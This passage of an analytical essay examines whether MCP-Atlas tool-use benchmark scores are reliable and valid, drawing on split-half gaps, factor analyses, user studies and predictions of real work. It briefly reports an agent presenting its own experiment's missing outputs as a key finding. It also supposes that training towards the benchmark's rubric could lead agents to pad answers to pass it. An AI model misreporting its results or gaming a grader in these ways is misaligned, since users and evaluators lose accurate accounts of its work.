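| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 57.0% | +5.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.2% | 39.2% | +2.0 |
| Muse Spark | 82.4% | 82.0% | +0.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.0% | 64.8% | −0.8 |
| **Average of all 20** | **68.2%** | **62.6%** | **+5.6** |

Nineteen out of 20 is weaker evidence against chance than it sounds, because all the models took the same tasks. If the public half happened to get more of the easy ones, nearly every model would do better on it. With the invented components, a random split would produce an average gap this large, in either direction, about one time in 200. If all the models passed and failed exactly the same tasks, it would happen about one time in 16. Chance could therefore explain the gap, but that is not very likely.

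The halves may also differ in difficulty for a reason other than chance. Bandi and colleagues describe the split as random, but they also say the public half preserves the benchmark's mix of domains and complexity, which should make the halves more alike. Scale AI may have checked the public tasks more carefully before releasing them, which would leave more faulty claims in the private half. Outsiders can't confirm this without seeing the private tasks.

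The more worrying explanation is that models trained on the public tasks. If this caused most of the gap, newer models should have larger gaps than older ones, and they don't. Eight of the 20 models were already in the December 2025 ranking, before the first paper on the benchmark appeared, and their gaps average 6.0 points. The other 12 average 5.3. o3 Pro, which OpenAI released in June 2025, has one of the largest gaps, at 8.6 points. Bandi and colleagues don't say when the public half was released, but training on it can hardly explain o3 Pro's result.

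This check can't rule out a small effect of exposure on a particular newer model. It also misses exposure during the test. Scale AI re-scored the older models in 2026, and many tasks include web search, so an agent could in principle have found the public claims online. To check for this, Scale AI could search its saved trajectories for visits to the dataset's page.

The gap also varies by developer, averaging 8.4 points for OpenAI's six models, 5.2 for Google's four and 4.8 for Anthropic's six. Bandi and colleagues treat this as a reason for further checks and not as evidence of contamination, which seems right. OpenAI's gaps all lie between 7.0 and 9.6 points, closer together than they would normally be if luck affected each model independently. Related models probably succeed and fail on many of the same tasks, so these six gaps provide less evidence than six independent ones would.

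The two halves also give a direct estimate of reliability. The average gap between them affects the absolute scores but not the ranking, so reliability depends on how much the gap varies between models. The standard deviation of the gap is 2.8 points, which implies an error of about 1.4 points in a full score. This error is small compared with the 11.7-point spread of the 20 models, so reliability is 0.99. The rank correlation between the halves is 0.98. But the minimum detectable difference is just under 4 points, so the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones much better than it separates models with similar scores. For example, GPT-5.4 ranks seventh on the public half and tenth on the private half.

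Anyone who runs only the public tasks should compare the result with other public scores. A public score would be 2.8 points too high on average for comparison with the leaderboard's full scores, and that difference is larger than the October gap between first and third place.

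## Do tool-use scores agree with one another and differ from other scores?

The public and private halves of MCP-Atlas rank models almost identically, but both use the same kind of task, the same harness and the same judge. Their agreement can't show whether the ranking reflects tool use, general ability or a writing style that suits the judge. Telling these apart requires convergent evidence from tool-use scores obtained in other ways, and discriminant evidence from tests of other skills, such as factual recall.

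### Two skills and two ways of scoring them

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed collecting both kinds of evidence in a multitrait-multimethod matrix. A researcher measures several attributes, each by several methods, and tabulates the correlation between every pair of tests. In an invented example, a researcher gives many models two tests of tool use and two of factual knowledge. For each skill, a language model judges one test against a list of claims, and ordinary software scores the other with a fixed check. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities.

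| | Tool use, judge | Tool use, check | Knowledge, judge | Knowledge, check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, judge | (0.90) | | | |
| Tool use, check | 0.60 | (0.90) | | |
| Knowledge, judge | 0.42 | 0.12 | (0.90) | |
| Knowledge, check | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.60 | (0.90) |

This pattern supports the two constructs. Tests of the same skill correlate at 0.60 even though the scoring differs. Tests that share only a scoring method correlate at 0.42, and tests that share neither correlate at 0.12.

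I is easiest to see where these figures come from if each score's variance is 60% skill, 30% scoring method and 10% random error, and the two skills correlate at 0.2. If method effects are unrelated to anything else, then

correlation = skill share × correlation between the skills + method share (if the tests share a method)

For the two judged tests, this gives 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.42.

If skill accounts for 30% of the variance in scores and method for 60%, and the two skills are unrelated, tool-use and knowledge scores correlate at 0.60 when the judge marks both, while the two tests of tool use correlate at only 0.30. Reliability is still 0.90. A judge could cause this by giving long, tidy answers higher marks, because models that write them would gain marks on every test it scored.

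The comparison is not very informative unless the methods are very different. The three judges that Bandi and colleagues compared marked the same answers against the same claims, so their agreement is closer to evidence of reliability than to convergent evidence. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes a matrix for language models whose methods include paraphrasing a question and asking it in another language. For tool-use benchmarks, a state check on separate tasks would be a more useful second method.

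### A shared judge in real data

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted Campbell and Fiske's approach to 56 benchmarks of abilities and safety, using 53 models. They dropped eight benchmarks whose scores were too close together or too sensitive to formatting, then compared how the rest ranked the models.

A regression tested whether a shared concept or a shared score format better predicted similar rankings on tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests). With three format categories, the coefficient was 0.28 for shared format and 0.14 for shared concept. With only two categories, judge-scored tests and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.53 and the coefficient for concept fell to −0.06.

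This result is a reason for caution about claims rubrics, but it doesn't isolate the effect of judge bias. The judge-scored group included free-response refusal tests, so part of the effect may come from the difference between refusing and reasoning. The benchmarks were also all single-turn, and none tested tool use.

Desai and colleagues had trouble telling knowledge from reasoning, too. For this they used item response theory, which models the answer to each question instead of the total score. In its simplest form,

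chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. For each pair of benchmarks, they gave every model either one ability for both or a separate ability for each, then checked which version better predicted answers they had held back. Their measure of accuracy was the chance of ranking a correct answer above an incorrect one.

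Treating the two benchmarks in a pair as tests of separate abilities improved this measure by 0.011 when one tested knowledge and the other reasoning, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning. Two reasoning benchmarks were therefore no more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark. The improvement was 0.062 for refusal paired with over-refusal (declining harmless requests), which shows that the method can detect a distinction.

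A benchmark's name can also mislead. BBQ's accuracy score, which developers report as a measure of social bias, ranked models more as the reasoning tests did than as the other bias tests did.

### What tool-use scores agree with

Nobody seems to have published the correlations among MCP-Atlas, τ²-Bench, BFCL, Toolathlon and MCPMark. The most relevant data are in *One Capability or Many?* (Louis Yiven Zhu of Oxford, 2026; not the Zhu of the Agentic Benchmark Checklist), which analyses 12 benchmarks run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Its main sample has 96 model configurations with scores on all 12, including τ²-Bench and the banking tasks from τ³-bench.

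Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. Zhu classed four of the benchmarks as economic because they involve paid professional work or multi-step tool use. These four correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with each other. Two tool-use benchmarks with a correlation of 0.79 would therefore agree no more closely than the average pair in this set, which also includes graduate science questions and physics problems.

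When Zhu grouped the benchmarks by similarity, the banking tasks fell into a group of ten that included the science questions, while τ²-Bench, from the same family, branched off alone. This is poor evidence of convergent validity, although a ceiling effect could produce the same split, since scores bunched near the top can't correlate strongly with other scores.

*Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 recent models on the banking tasks. An automated annotator marked seven aspects of each trajectory, such as planning, choosing actions and recovering from errors, without seeing the model's name or the task's outcome. Guo and colleagues then predicted each model's task score using only data from other model families. Predictions from seven general benchmarks had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the actual scores, and adding the trajectory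 marks raised it to 0.78, so the general benchmarks evidently missed something. But the marks describe the same runs that produced the task scores, an advantage that an independent test of tool use wouldn't have.

Only three models have both an average trajectory mark and an MCP-Atlas score among the results above.

| Model | Reasoning tests | Knowledge test | Banking trajectory mark | MCP-Atlas pass rate |
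|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0 | 91.6 | 72.8 | 85.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.6 | 91.0 | 54.8 | 78.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.7 | 88.1 | 66.5 | 75.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beats GPT-5.5 on MCP-Atlas but is almost 12 points behind it on the banking trajectories, where only one of the 15 models did worse than Gemini. It was also first on Zhu's list of models that scored lower than predicted on GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. Whatever lowers its scores there apparently has little effect when it looks up facts. This pattern is worth following up, but it doesn't establish a correlation, because the harnesses differ, the reasoning settings may differ too, and a trajectory mark isn't a pass rate.

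Guo and colleagues' tables allow a rough comparison with general tests. Across all 15 models, the average trajectory mark has a rank correlation of 0.41 with reasoning scores and 0.32 with knowledge scores. Without Gemini 3.1 Pro, these rise to 0.55 and 0.45. The comparison is inconclusive because removing one model changes the correlations this much, and because the general scores mix published and local results obtained with different settings.

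Two ways of scoring the same tool use can also disagree. In *TerraBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about Earth-system data, the accuracy of numerical answers correlated at 0.36 with choosing the right tools, 0.36 with ordering them correctly and 0.19 with supplying the right inputs. These process scores might penalise valid alternative routes to an answer, so the weak correlations don't necessarily mean that answer accuracy is a poor measure of tool use.

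Weak correlations are easy to overinterpret as discriminant evidence. *AgentHop* (2026), which tests whether agents can combine evidence across cited papers, reports strong correlations with several reasoning and multi-step benchmarks but only 0.38 with BrowseComp, a web-research test. The paper presents this as a sign that its benchmark measures a distinct competence. But finding evidence on the web seems close to finding it in papers, so the low correlation could instead mean that two tests of similar skills fail to agree. With only ten models, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.8, which gives little support to either reading.

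### One factor behind many scores

Factor analysis is a way to find out whether a few hidden attributes could explain many correlations. For the scores x of one model, it assumes

x = Lf + e

where f contains the model's standing on each hidden factor, L contains the loadings (how strongly each test reflects each factor) and e is whatever is specific to a test, including error. If tool use were a distinct factor, tool-use benchmarks would load heavily on it and other benchmarks would not.

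Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor to explain it. Researchers have since found a similar pattern in language models. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three correlated factors among 29 models. Ilić and Gignac (2024) studied 591 models and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five.

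Zhu's standard test also supported a single factor, with no separate one for the economic benchmarks. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, after adjusting for release date, the four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on one of them. It would be hard to call that factor tool use, because AA-Omniscience, a test of broad knowledge, loaded on it more strongly (0.69) than τ²-Bench (0.50) or the banking tasks (0.54).

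The benchmarks still contained some information beyond the general score. A simple average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variance in an economic benchmark that Zhu left out, and three factors explained 81%. The factors predicted better than the average with linear methods, which fitted best, but worse with tree-based ones. They also improved predictions for most of the other benchmarks, so the gain isn't specific to economic tasks.

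### Is the general factor just size?

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for model size. The data are the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 groups of multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard. The questions test skills such as tracking shuffled objects and detecting sarcasm, and none involve tools.

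The average rank correlation between groups was 0.64. After Kearns removed the part that size could predict, it fell to 0.48. So size explains some of the agreement, but most of it remains. (Size here means the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model, which leaves out how much data the model trained on and how good that data was.)

In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the groups shared. Kearns then fitted a "structured capabilities model", in which model size influences several capabilities, these influence the scores, and the scores can contain measurement error. The model also applies a logistic transformation, because accuracy can't rise above 100% and rarely falls far below the level of guessing. The dominant factor disappeared, and Kearns concludes that it was illusory. A version with the transformation but without size suggests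 a different explanation.

| Logistic transformation | Size included | Largest factor | Second-largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 72% | 16% |
| Yes | No | 41% | 37% |
| Yes | Yes | 41% | 36% |

The transformation, not the adjustment for size, split up the dominant factor. Zhu first misread this result as an effect of scale and used that reading to set a threshold for the date adjustment, but later corrected the mistake.

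After accounting for complexity, the structured model fit better than the same model without size. It also predicted held-out groups of questions with a lower average error than an existing method (1.16 versus 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). Kearns usefully separates size from other influences, but this doesn't show that general ability is an illusion or provide a way to identify tool use.

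### When agreement is cheap

If nearly all scores rise with general ability, two benchmarks can agree without measuring the same specific skill. In *Benchmark^2* (2026), for example, tests of instruction following and emotional intelligence ranked models similarly, with a Kendall correlation of 0.80.

Two benchmarks that both reflect general ability correlate more strongly when the models in the sample differ more in that ability. Suppose each benchmark reflects general ability plus an unrelated part with a standard deviation of 6 points. If general ability has a standard deviation of 12 points across the models, the correlation is 12² / (12² + 6²) = 0.80. If the same benchmarks are given to models that are much more alike, with a standard deviation of 2 points in general ability, the correlation is 2² / (2² + 6²) = 0.10.

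Published results conflict on whether other benchmarks predict agent performance. *PACE* (2026) argues that cheaper tests without tools can predict how well models do as agents. *APTBench* (2025) found weak and mostly negative correlations between general benchmarks and agent benchmarks, including two parts of τ²-Bench. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025), from the AI company Kamiwaza, also reports that traditional rankings poorly predict results on office-style tasks, based on 35 configurations of mostly open models. The range of models tested could affect all of these findings, as could any real difference between the skills.

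A partial correlation is the usual remedy. It estimates how strongly two scores x and y would correlate among models with the same general ability g:

partial r = (r(xy) − r(xg) × r(yg)) / √[(1 − r(xg)²)(1 − r(yg)²)]

If two tool-use benchmarks each correlate at 0.88 with general ability and at 0.79 with each other, their partial correlation controlling for general ability is only 0.07. If they instead correlate at 0.90 with each other, it is 0.56, which would be good evidence that both measure something more specific than general ability. Small differences between high correlations therefore matter a lot, and they are hard to estimate.

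The result also depends on how g, the estimate of general ability, is calculated. Removing an average that includes tool-use benchmarks would also remove some of the tool-use ability the researcher wants to find. A noisy average would leave some general ability behind, which could look like a tool-use factor. If planning is part of both general ability and tool-use competency, removing it changes the construct. A defender of MCP-Atlas can reasonably say that competency includes planning, but then has to accept that much of the score isn't specific to tools.

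### Are models a population?

These statistics were developed for large samples of people who take a test independently, and models differ greatly from such a sample. Kearns notes that developers may release only the models that did well in internal tests, that the available models change quickly, and that design choices such as size influence nearly every score.

The 20 models in the revised MCP-Atlas paper are also related, because they come from six developers, who often reuse data and training methods. If half the variance in each of two scores came from differences between developers, those 20 models would give about as much information about the correlation as ten unrelated ones. A correlation of 0.80 would then have a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.95, instead of the 0.55 to 0.92 expected from 20 unrelated models.

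A deeper problem is that correlations between scores may reflect shared training goals. If developers work on mathematics, coding and tool use at the same time, newer models will improve at all three, even if the skills have nothing in common inside the model. Zhu notes that uniformly positive correlations are consistent with either a single capability or several that improve together. In the main sample, release date accounted for about half the variance in the first factor. Removing the date trend lowered that factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the interval for the drop included zero.

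The correlations can still describe the models on a leaderboard. A company choosing among 20 models can use the correlations among those 20 without imagining a wider population. The objection applies when someone uses the correlations to argue that tool-use competency is a distinct attribute of models in general.

Researchers can reduce the problem by treating each family of models, rather than each model, as the unit of sampling. Desai and colleagues did this when calculating their intervals, and their main findings also held when they analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately. Guo and colleagues predicted each family from the others, which serves a similar purpose.

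Comparing models within a family helps because they share more of their background. DeepSeek V4 Pro beats DeepSeek V4 Flash on reasoning, knowledge and the banking trajectories, as expected if general ability drives all three scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro also beats Gemini 3.6 Flash on reasoning and knowledge, but trails it by 11 points on the banking trajectories. Similarly, OpenAI's o3 Pro is strong at reasoning but ranks 19th of 20 on MCP-Atlas. These cases show that tool-use scores can differ from reasoning scores, but not why. For both Gemini 3.1 Pro and o3 Pro, how the model handles the interface might matter more than its competency.

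Training copies of one model, each in a single skill, would give more convincing evidence. If the constructs in the invented matrix are sound, training in tool calls should raise both tool-use scores and leave both knowledge scores nearly unchanged. If training in writing style raises both judged scores, the judge is the common cause. Kearns calls for interventions on models because factor analysis of existing scores can't establish causes.

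Guo and colleagues ran a more limited test, editing single steps in 38 saved cases. Most kinds of edit left the average score unchanged, and one repair to a tool's name led to success once but not again. Correcting one step is very different from improving a skill, so these results provide little evidence about whether the skill exists.

### Does the same score mean the same thing for every model?

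A ranking also assumes measurement invariance, which means that models with the same competency should have the same chance of each result, whatever family they belong to. In the item response formula, a task's difficulty b should therefore be the same for every family. Suppose two models from different families both have an ability of 0, but a Notion task has a difficulty of 0 for the first family and 1 for the second, because the second family's models misread the tool descriptions. The first model then has a 50% chance of passing and the second has 27%, even though their competency is the same.

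In factor models, researchers test invariance in stages. If the loadings are the same in each family, researchers can compare how scores relate to the construct. Comparing average scores, as a leaderboard does, also requires equal intercepts. This means that models with the same ability have the same expected score on each test.

Some tool-use benchmark results hint at a failure of invariance. For example, there is a gap between Grok 4's database and Notion scores on MCPMark, and a wide gap between OpenAI's models' scores on the public and private halves of MCP-Atlas. Neither result proves such a failure. The difference between servers might reflect a real difference in skill, if skill with Notion is part of the construct, and luck may account for some of both gaps.

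A proper test needs each model's result on each task, and enough models from each developer to separate their particular strengths and weaknesses from their overall ability. The revised MCP-Atlas paper has at most six models per developer, too few to estimate separate difficulties for 1,000 tasks. Scale AI could start by grouping tasks that share a server, then rerun models from different developers that have similar overall pass rates and check whether they still differ on the same servers.

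## Does the score predict tool use outside the benchmark?

A company that uses an MCP-Atlas pass rate to choose an agent relies on extrapolation, the third inference in Kane's chain. The risk depends on how much the company's work differs from the benchmark. The work might involve new requests for the same servers, servers that MCP-Atlas doesn't include, or real customers who explain their requests poorly and want the agent to act on them.

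A model that does well on MCP-Atlas will very probably do well on other tasks that the same authors write for the same 36 servers, because models rank in almost exactly the same order on the benchmark's public and private halves. This prediction holds only for a limited time, since Bandi and colleagues describe their ranking as a snapshot of how the servers behaved in May 2026 and plan to re-score models when they detect drift.

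### Unfamiliar servers

Bandi and colleagues designed the distractors to test the "unknown-tools" problem, in which an agent has to discover which tools are relevant before it can use them. But an agent can be unsure which tool a request needs even when it is familiar with all of them. Most models have probably been trained on public documentation and published code for Slack, GitHub and Wikipedia, while a company's own stock-control system has neither.

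A researcher could separate skill from familiarity by renaming a task's tools and their inputs and rewriting the descriptions accurately, while keeping the data and correct answer the same. The same models would attempt both versions in the same week. Scores should drop little for an agent that works from the descriptions, and more for one that relies on remembered usage. Two different rewrites would help show whether a drop came from unfamiliar names or a clumsy description.

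A training experiment would test transfer more directly. A developer could train a copy of a model on tasks from 24 of the servers, then compare it with the original on new tasks from those 24 and on tasks from the other 12. If the score rose by 12 points on the familiar servers and 3 on the others, about a quarter of the gain would have transferred. Bandi and colleagues report neither experiment, though they recommend that future work vary the distractors.

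Without such tests, the likely size of the problem has to come from a guess. MCPMark's results suggested that a model's performance on one server departs from its general level by about 8 points. If that also holds for MCP-Atlas, the gap between two models on k new servers will differ from their gap on the original 36 with a standard deviation of

8 × √(2 × (1/k + 1/36)) points

This is 11.5 points for one new server and 5.0 for six. A 10-point lead on MCP-Atlas would reverse about one time in five on a single new server and about one time in 45 across six. The calculation leaves out luck in the tasks and runs. It also assumes that the new servers resemble the old ones, which Scale AI chose partly because they were stable and well documented.

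### Real users

In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, replaced that model with people and kept everything else the same, including the agent (GPT-4o) and the benchmark's scoring software.

Before involving people, Seshadri and colleagues ran all 115 retail tasks with four different models as the customer. The agent succeeded on 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same agent's score therefore varied by almost 9 points depending on the simulator. Each figure averages only three runs, so the 95% interval for the largest gap is roughly 1 to 17 points. They also couldn't tell whether the agent scored higher with Sonnet 4.5 because that model is more capable or because it may have seen the tasks in training.

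The human study used 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. A task's level was the number of times GPT-4o succeeded at it in five runs, playing both agent and customer. Roughly 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each received written instructions for four tasks and typed their requests to the agent.

With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time on the 18 tasks. By design, its success rate with simulated customers averages 50% on these tasks, so the overall shortfall is about 5 points. The 67.8% success rate with simulated customers is not comparable because it covers the full set of tasks, which is easier on average.

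That difference is small because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. With real people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with a simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulations. The average error across all levels of simulated success, ignoring direction, was 15.1 points.

Part of the error on the hardest tasks is probably a selection effect, because the same five runs seem to have both sorted the tasks and supplied the simulated success rates. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so a group chosen for having no successes will include some tasks with true rates above zero. If all true rates were equally likely beforehand, tasks with no successes in five runs would have an average true rate of 14%, which would explain nearly half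 of the 30.8 points. The same correction lowers the 60% level only to 57%, so the overestimate there is harder to explain this way, although it is based on three tasks.

The errors also varied between groups of users. Among the Americans, the simulated customers had an average error of 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English and 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English. The agent succeeded 39.4% of the time with the first group and 50.6% with the second. This difference in success remained significant after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over (33.4% against 52.1%), but only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. Seshadri and colleagues selected participants by race and dialect together, so the study can't show that dialect alone was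 the cause. Success rates for young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 43.5% and 46.2%, and the differences across countries were not statistically significant.

Even this study differs from real customer service, because the participants were acting out instructions. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with human participants and 45 with simulated customers. They attributed 62.2% of the failures with participants to the user and 24.5% to the agent, compared with 40.0% and 48.9% with simulated customers. A participant who skips a line of the instructions can make the agent fail. Real customers have no instructions to skip, but they do forget details and change their minds, which an agent has to cope with.

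The study also used only one agent, so it can't show whether real users lower every agent's success by a similar amount. If they do, a ranking based on simulated users is still correct, and only the percentages are misleading. But the ranking could also change if some agents cope much better with vague or unusual requests. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) also replaces simulated users with real ones, on both airline and retail tasks, and adds a survey in which users judge how well the agent did. The survey can identify cases where the agent leaves the database correct but the customer dissatisfied.

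MCP-Atlas has no simulated customer to replace, but its requests could still be unrealistic, because the writers had to make each one unambiguous. To test this, Scale AI could tell ordinary people what information is needed in each of a few hundred tasks, have them write the requests, and rerun the models on the new requests to which the claims still apply.

### Work that people grade by hand

The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own employees' work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of Epoch's general benchmark index, but on the employees' work, which was graded by hand, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable.

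The index isn't a tool-use benchmark, so this result can't show that MCP-Atlas would miss the same difference, but it does show how much a summary score can hide. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the earlier GPT-6 Astra 166 points on the index and Fable 5.1 164. On software engineering alone, though, Fable led 167 to 164.

The 17-point gap is also imprecise. Epoch's October round had only 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If the gap between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% interval around a 17-point average gap over 11 tasks would run from about 0 to 34. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had both averaged 65% in that round (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

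Epoch's scoring resembles a claims rubric, since a score is the share of rubric items that the work meets. However, work that met 82% of the items would pass at MCP-Atlas's threshold of 0.75, while Epoch wants 100% before it hands a task over to a model. One of the October failures shows why. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models, a mistake an agent can make even if every tool call is correct.

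The finding that "none met the standard" partly reflects which tasks Epoch kept. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

### A study that would test the prediction

Bandi and colleagues report no results from deployed products for the 20 models they tested. The nearest substitute is the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents complete freelance projects in areas such as architecture, video, data analysis and web applications. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports Remote Labor Index scores for three models that can be roughly matched with MCP-Atlas results.

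| Model | MCP-Atlas pass rate | Freelance projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.3% | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.2% | 8.3% |
| Fable 5 (5.1 on MCP-Atlas) | 87.2% | 16.1% |

The order is the same in both columns, but three models would fall in the same order by chance one time in six, and newer models tend to improve at everything together. The gap between the two columns' scores is more informative. An 87% pass rate on MCP-Atlas does not mean that an agent can do most of a freelancer's work, though much of the gap comes from skills like 3D design that MCP-Atlas was not designed to test.

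Predictive evidence seems scarce for other benchmarks too. Caban cites a review of 84 academic and industry papers in which 83% of the evaluations covered technical performance, 30% included human-centred evaluation and only 15% combined the two.

A proper study would need an outcome from real use. For example, several companies could send each incoming request to one of 20 models at random, all in the same harness. Otherwise, companies would give their hardest requests to the models they trust most, which would make those models look worse. A week later, someone who didn't know which model had handled a request would record whether the user got what they needed without anyone having to fix the work. With 500 requests per model, random error in each success rate would be about 2 percentage points. If each check took 11 minutes, as it did for the experts who audited MCP-Atlas's verdicts, checking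 all 10,000 requests would take about 1,800 hours.

Benchmarks built from professional work are cheaper than measuring this outcome but don't replace it. Professionals wrote the tasks for APEX-Agents, a test of banking, consulting and legal work, and language models then helped make them harder. Epoch AI's *what do economic value benchmarks tell us* notes that making the tasks harder may have made them less like actual work.

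The main result would be the correlation between pass rate and success at work. The table shows this correlation in more practical terms, assuming that both measures are normally distributed and that success at work has a standard deviation of 10 points across models.

| Correlation | Chance that the higher-scoring of two models does better at work | 95% range around predicted success | 95% interval for the correlation with 20 models |
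|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | ±19 points | −0.16 to 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 67% | ±17 points | 0.07 to 0.77 |
| 0.7 | 75% | ±14 points | 0.37 to 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 86% | ±9 points | 0.76 to 0.96 |

A correlation of 0.7 would make the pass rate useful for drawing up a shortlist, but even 0.9 wouldn't be enough to choose among the top models. The top ten models' scores in October had a standard deviation of 2.1 points, compared with 11.7 for the 20 models in the paper. With that narrower spread, a correlation of 0.9 across the 20 models would fall to about 0.35 among the top ten. The higher-scoring of two top models would then do better at work about 61% of the time.

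The study should also check whether the pass rate improves on predictions from a general benchmark index. If both correlate at 0.7 with success at work and at 0.88 with each other, using them together raises the correlation only to 0.72. MCP-Atlas would then predict tool use at work, but hardly better than a test without tools could. The 20 models should come from as many developers as possible.

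### When developers train towards the test

Any such correlation could also weaken after the study ended. Hong and colleagues compare some AI training to coaching a pupil for the SAT, the American college entrance test. Training a model for MCP-Atlas in this way is fairly easy because the public half includes tools, claims and reference trajectories. A developer can study what kind of answer passes and then write thousands of similar tasks for the same servers. But Bandi and colleagues hope the benchmark will guide training towards the stages at which models fail, which could lead to real improvements.

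The private half would expose a model that had memorised the public answers, but not one that had learned the quirks of the 36 servers, because both halves use the same servers. If a model gains 10 points on both halves after training, it might gain 8 points on other servers or only 1, and the benchmark would not show which.

Bandi and colleagues' proposal for "claim-aware stopping criteria" shows how hard it is to separate good training from coaching. It is meant to address the fact that many agents stop before they have found everything a task requires. Outside the benchmark there is no list of claims, so the agent has to guess what one would include. It might learn to check its work more thoroughly, which would help nearly everyone. It might also learn to report every intermediate fact, which would help with the rubric but give unwanted detail to a user who only needed a version number.

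The damage depends on whether some developers do more of this than others. Split the score, as before, into competency C and other recurring influences I, and suppose that only C affects success at work. Ignoring random error, the pass rate's correlation with success at work can't exceed

√(Var(C) / (Var(C) + Var(I)))

if C and I are uncorrelated. With variances of 100 and 20, this limit is 0.91. If uneven training towards the test raises the variance of I to 120, it falls to 0.67. If all developers trained equally hard towards the test and gained equally from it, the correlation and the ranking wouldn't change at all, but every score would rise without any gain in competency. Uneven coaching therefore spoils comparisons between models, and even coaching spoils comparisons over time.

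### Four uses of one number

How much of this matters depends on what someone wants to do with the score.

| Use | What the score has to support | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | One model does better than another on work of a stated kind | New tasks; for broader claims, new servers |
| Tracking progress | Models have improved, and not just their scores | Old models rerun in the same conditions; servers that no developer trained on |
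| Choosing a product | One agent suits a particular company best | A trial with the company's own requests, tools and harness |
| Certifying reliability | Serious failures are rarer than a stated limit | A large test in which serious failures can happen and someone records them |

MCP-Atlas comes closest to supporting the first use, at least for look-up tasks and for models that are well apart.

A single pass rate can hide most of what changed from one model to the next. GPT-5.4 failed about 294 of the 1,000 tasks, and Bandi and colleagues attribute about 122 of those failures to stopping early. GPT-5.5 failed 247, only about 9 of them from stopping early. Yet its pass rate was just 4.7 points higher, because other failures became more common. Failures with no tool call rose from about 9 to 32, and logical errors from about 6 to 28. A language model assigned these categories, so the smaller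 changes may not be real, but the drop in early stopping is too large to dismiss. People whose work had suffered from unfinished answers might have noticed a big improvement, while others might have noticed none.

Unlike the benchmark's makers, a company choosing a product can test agents on its own work. If it gives two agents the same 200 requests and they get different results on a fifth of them, a lead of more than about 6 points will be statistically significant. The company can also consider things the pass rate leaves out, such as speed. Muse Spark passed 82.2% of the MCP-Atlas tasks and took 121 seconds per task on average, while Claude Opus 4.7 passed 79.1% and took 71 seconds. If a customer is waiting, saving 50 seconds may well matter more than a pass rate 3 points higher.

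Higher stakes also call for more consistent marking. Caban proposes that agreement between markers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, should be at least 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 when the score is used to decide whether to deploy a system. Agreement between people and MCP-Atlas's original judge was probably below all three.

A pass rate is the wrong kind of number for certification because it counts a wrong museum date and a wrong drug dose as one failure each, while a certifier cares mainly about the dose. It is also hard to prove that serious errors are rare. If an agent makes none in n independent tests, the 95% upper limit on its serious-error rate is about 3/n. A clean record on 1,000 tasks is therefore compatible with a rate of 0.3%, or 30 serious errors a day for a company that handles 10,000 requests a day. MCP-Atlas can't provide even that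 record for actions like payments and deletions, because its tasks don't include any. Bandi and colleagues recommend the benchmark for diagnosing failures and warn against treating a score as proof that an agent can be trusted where lives, private data or other high stakes are involved.
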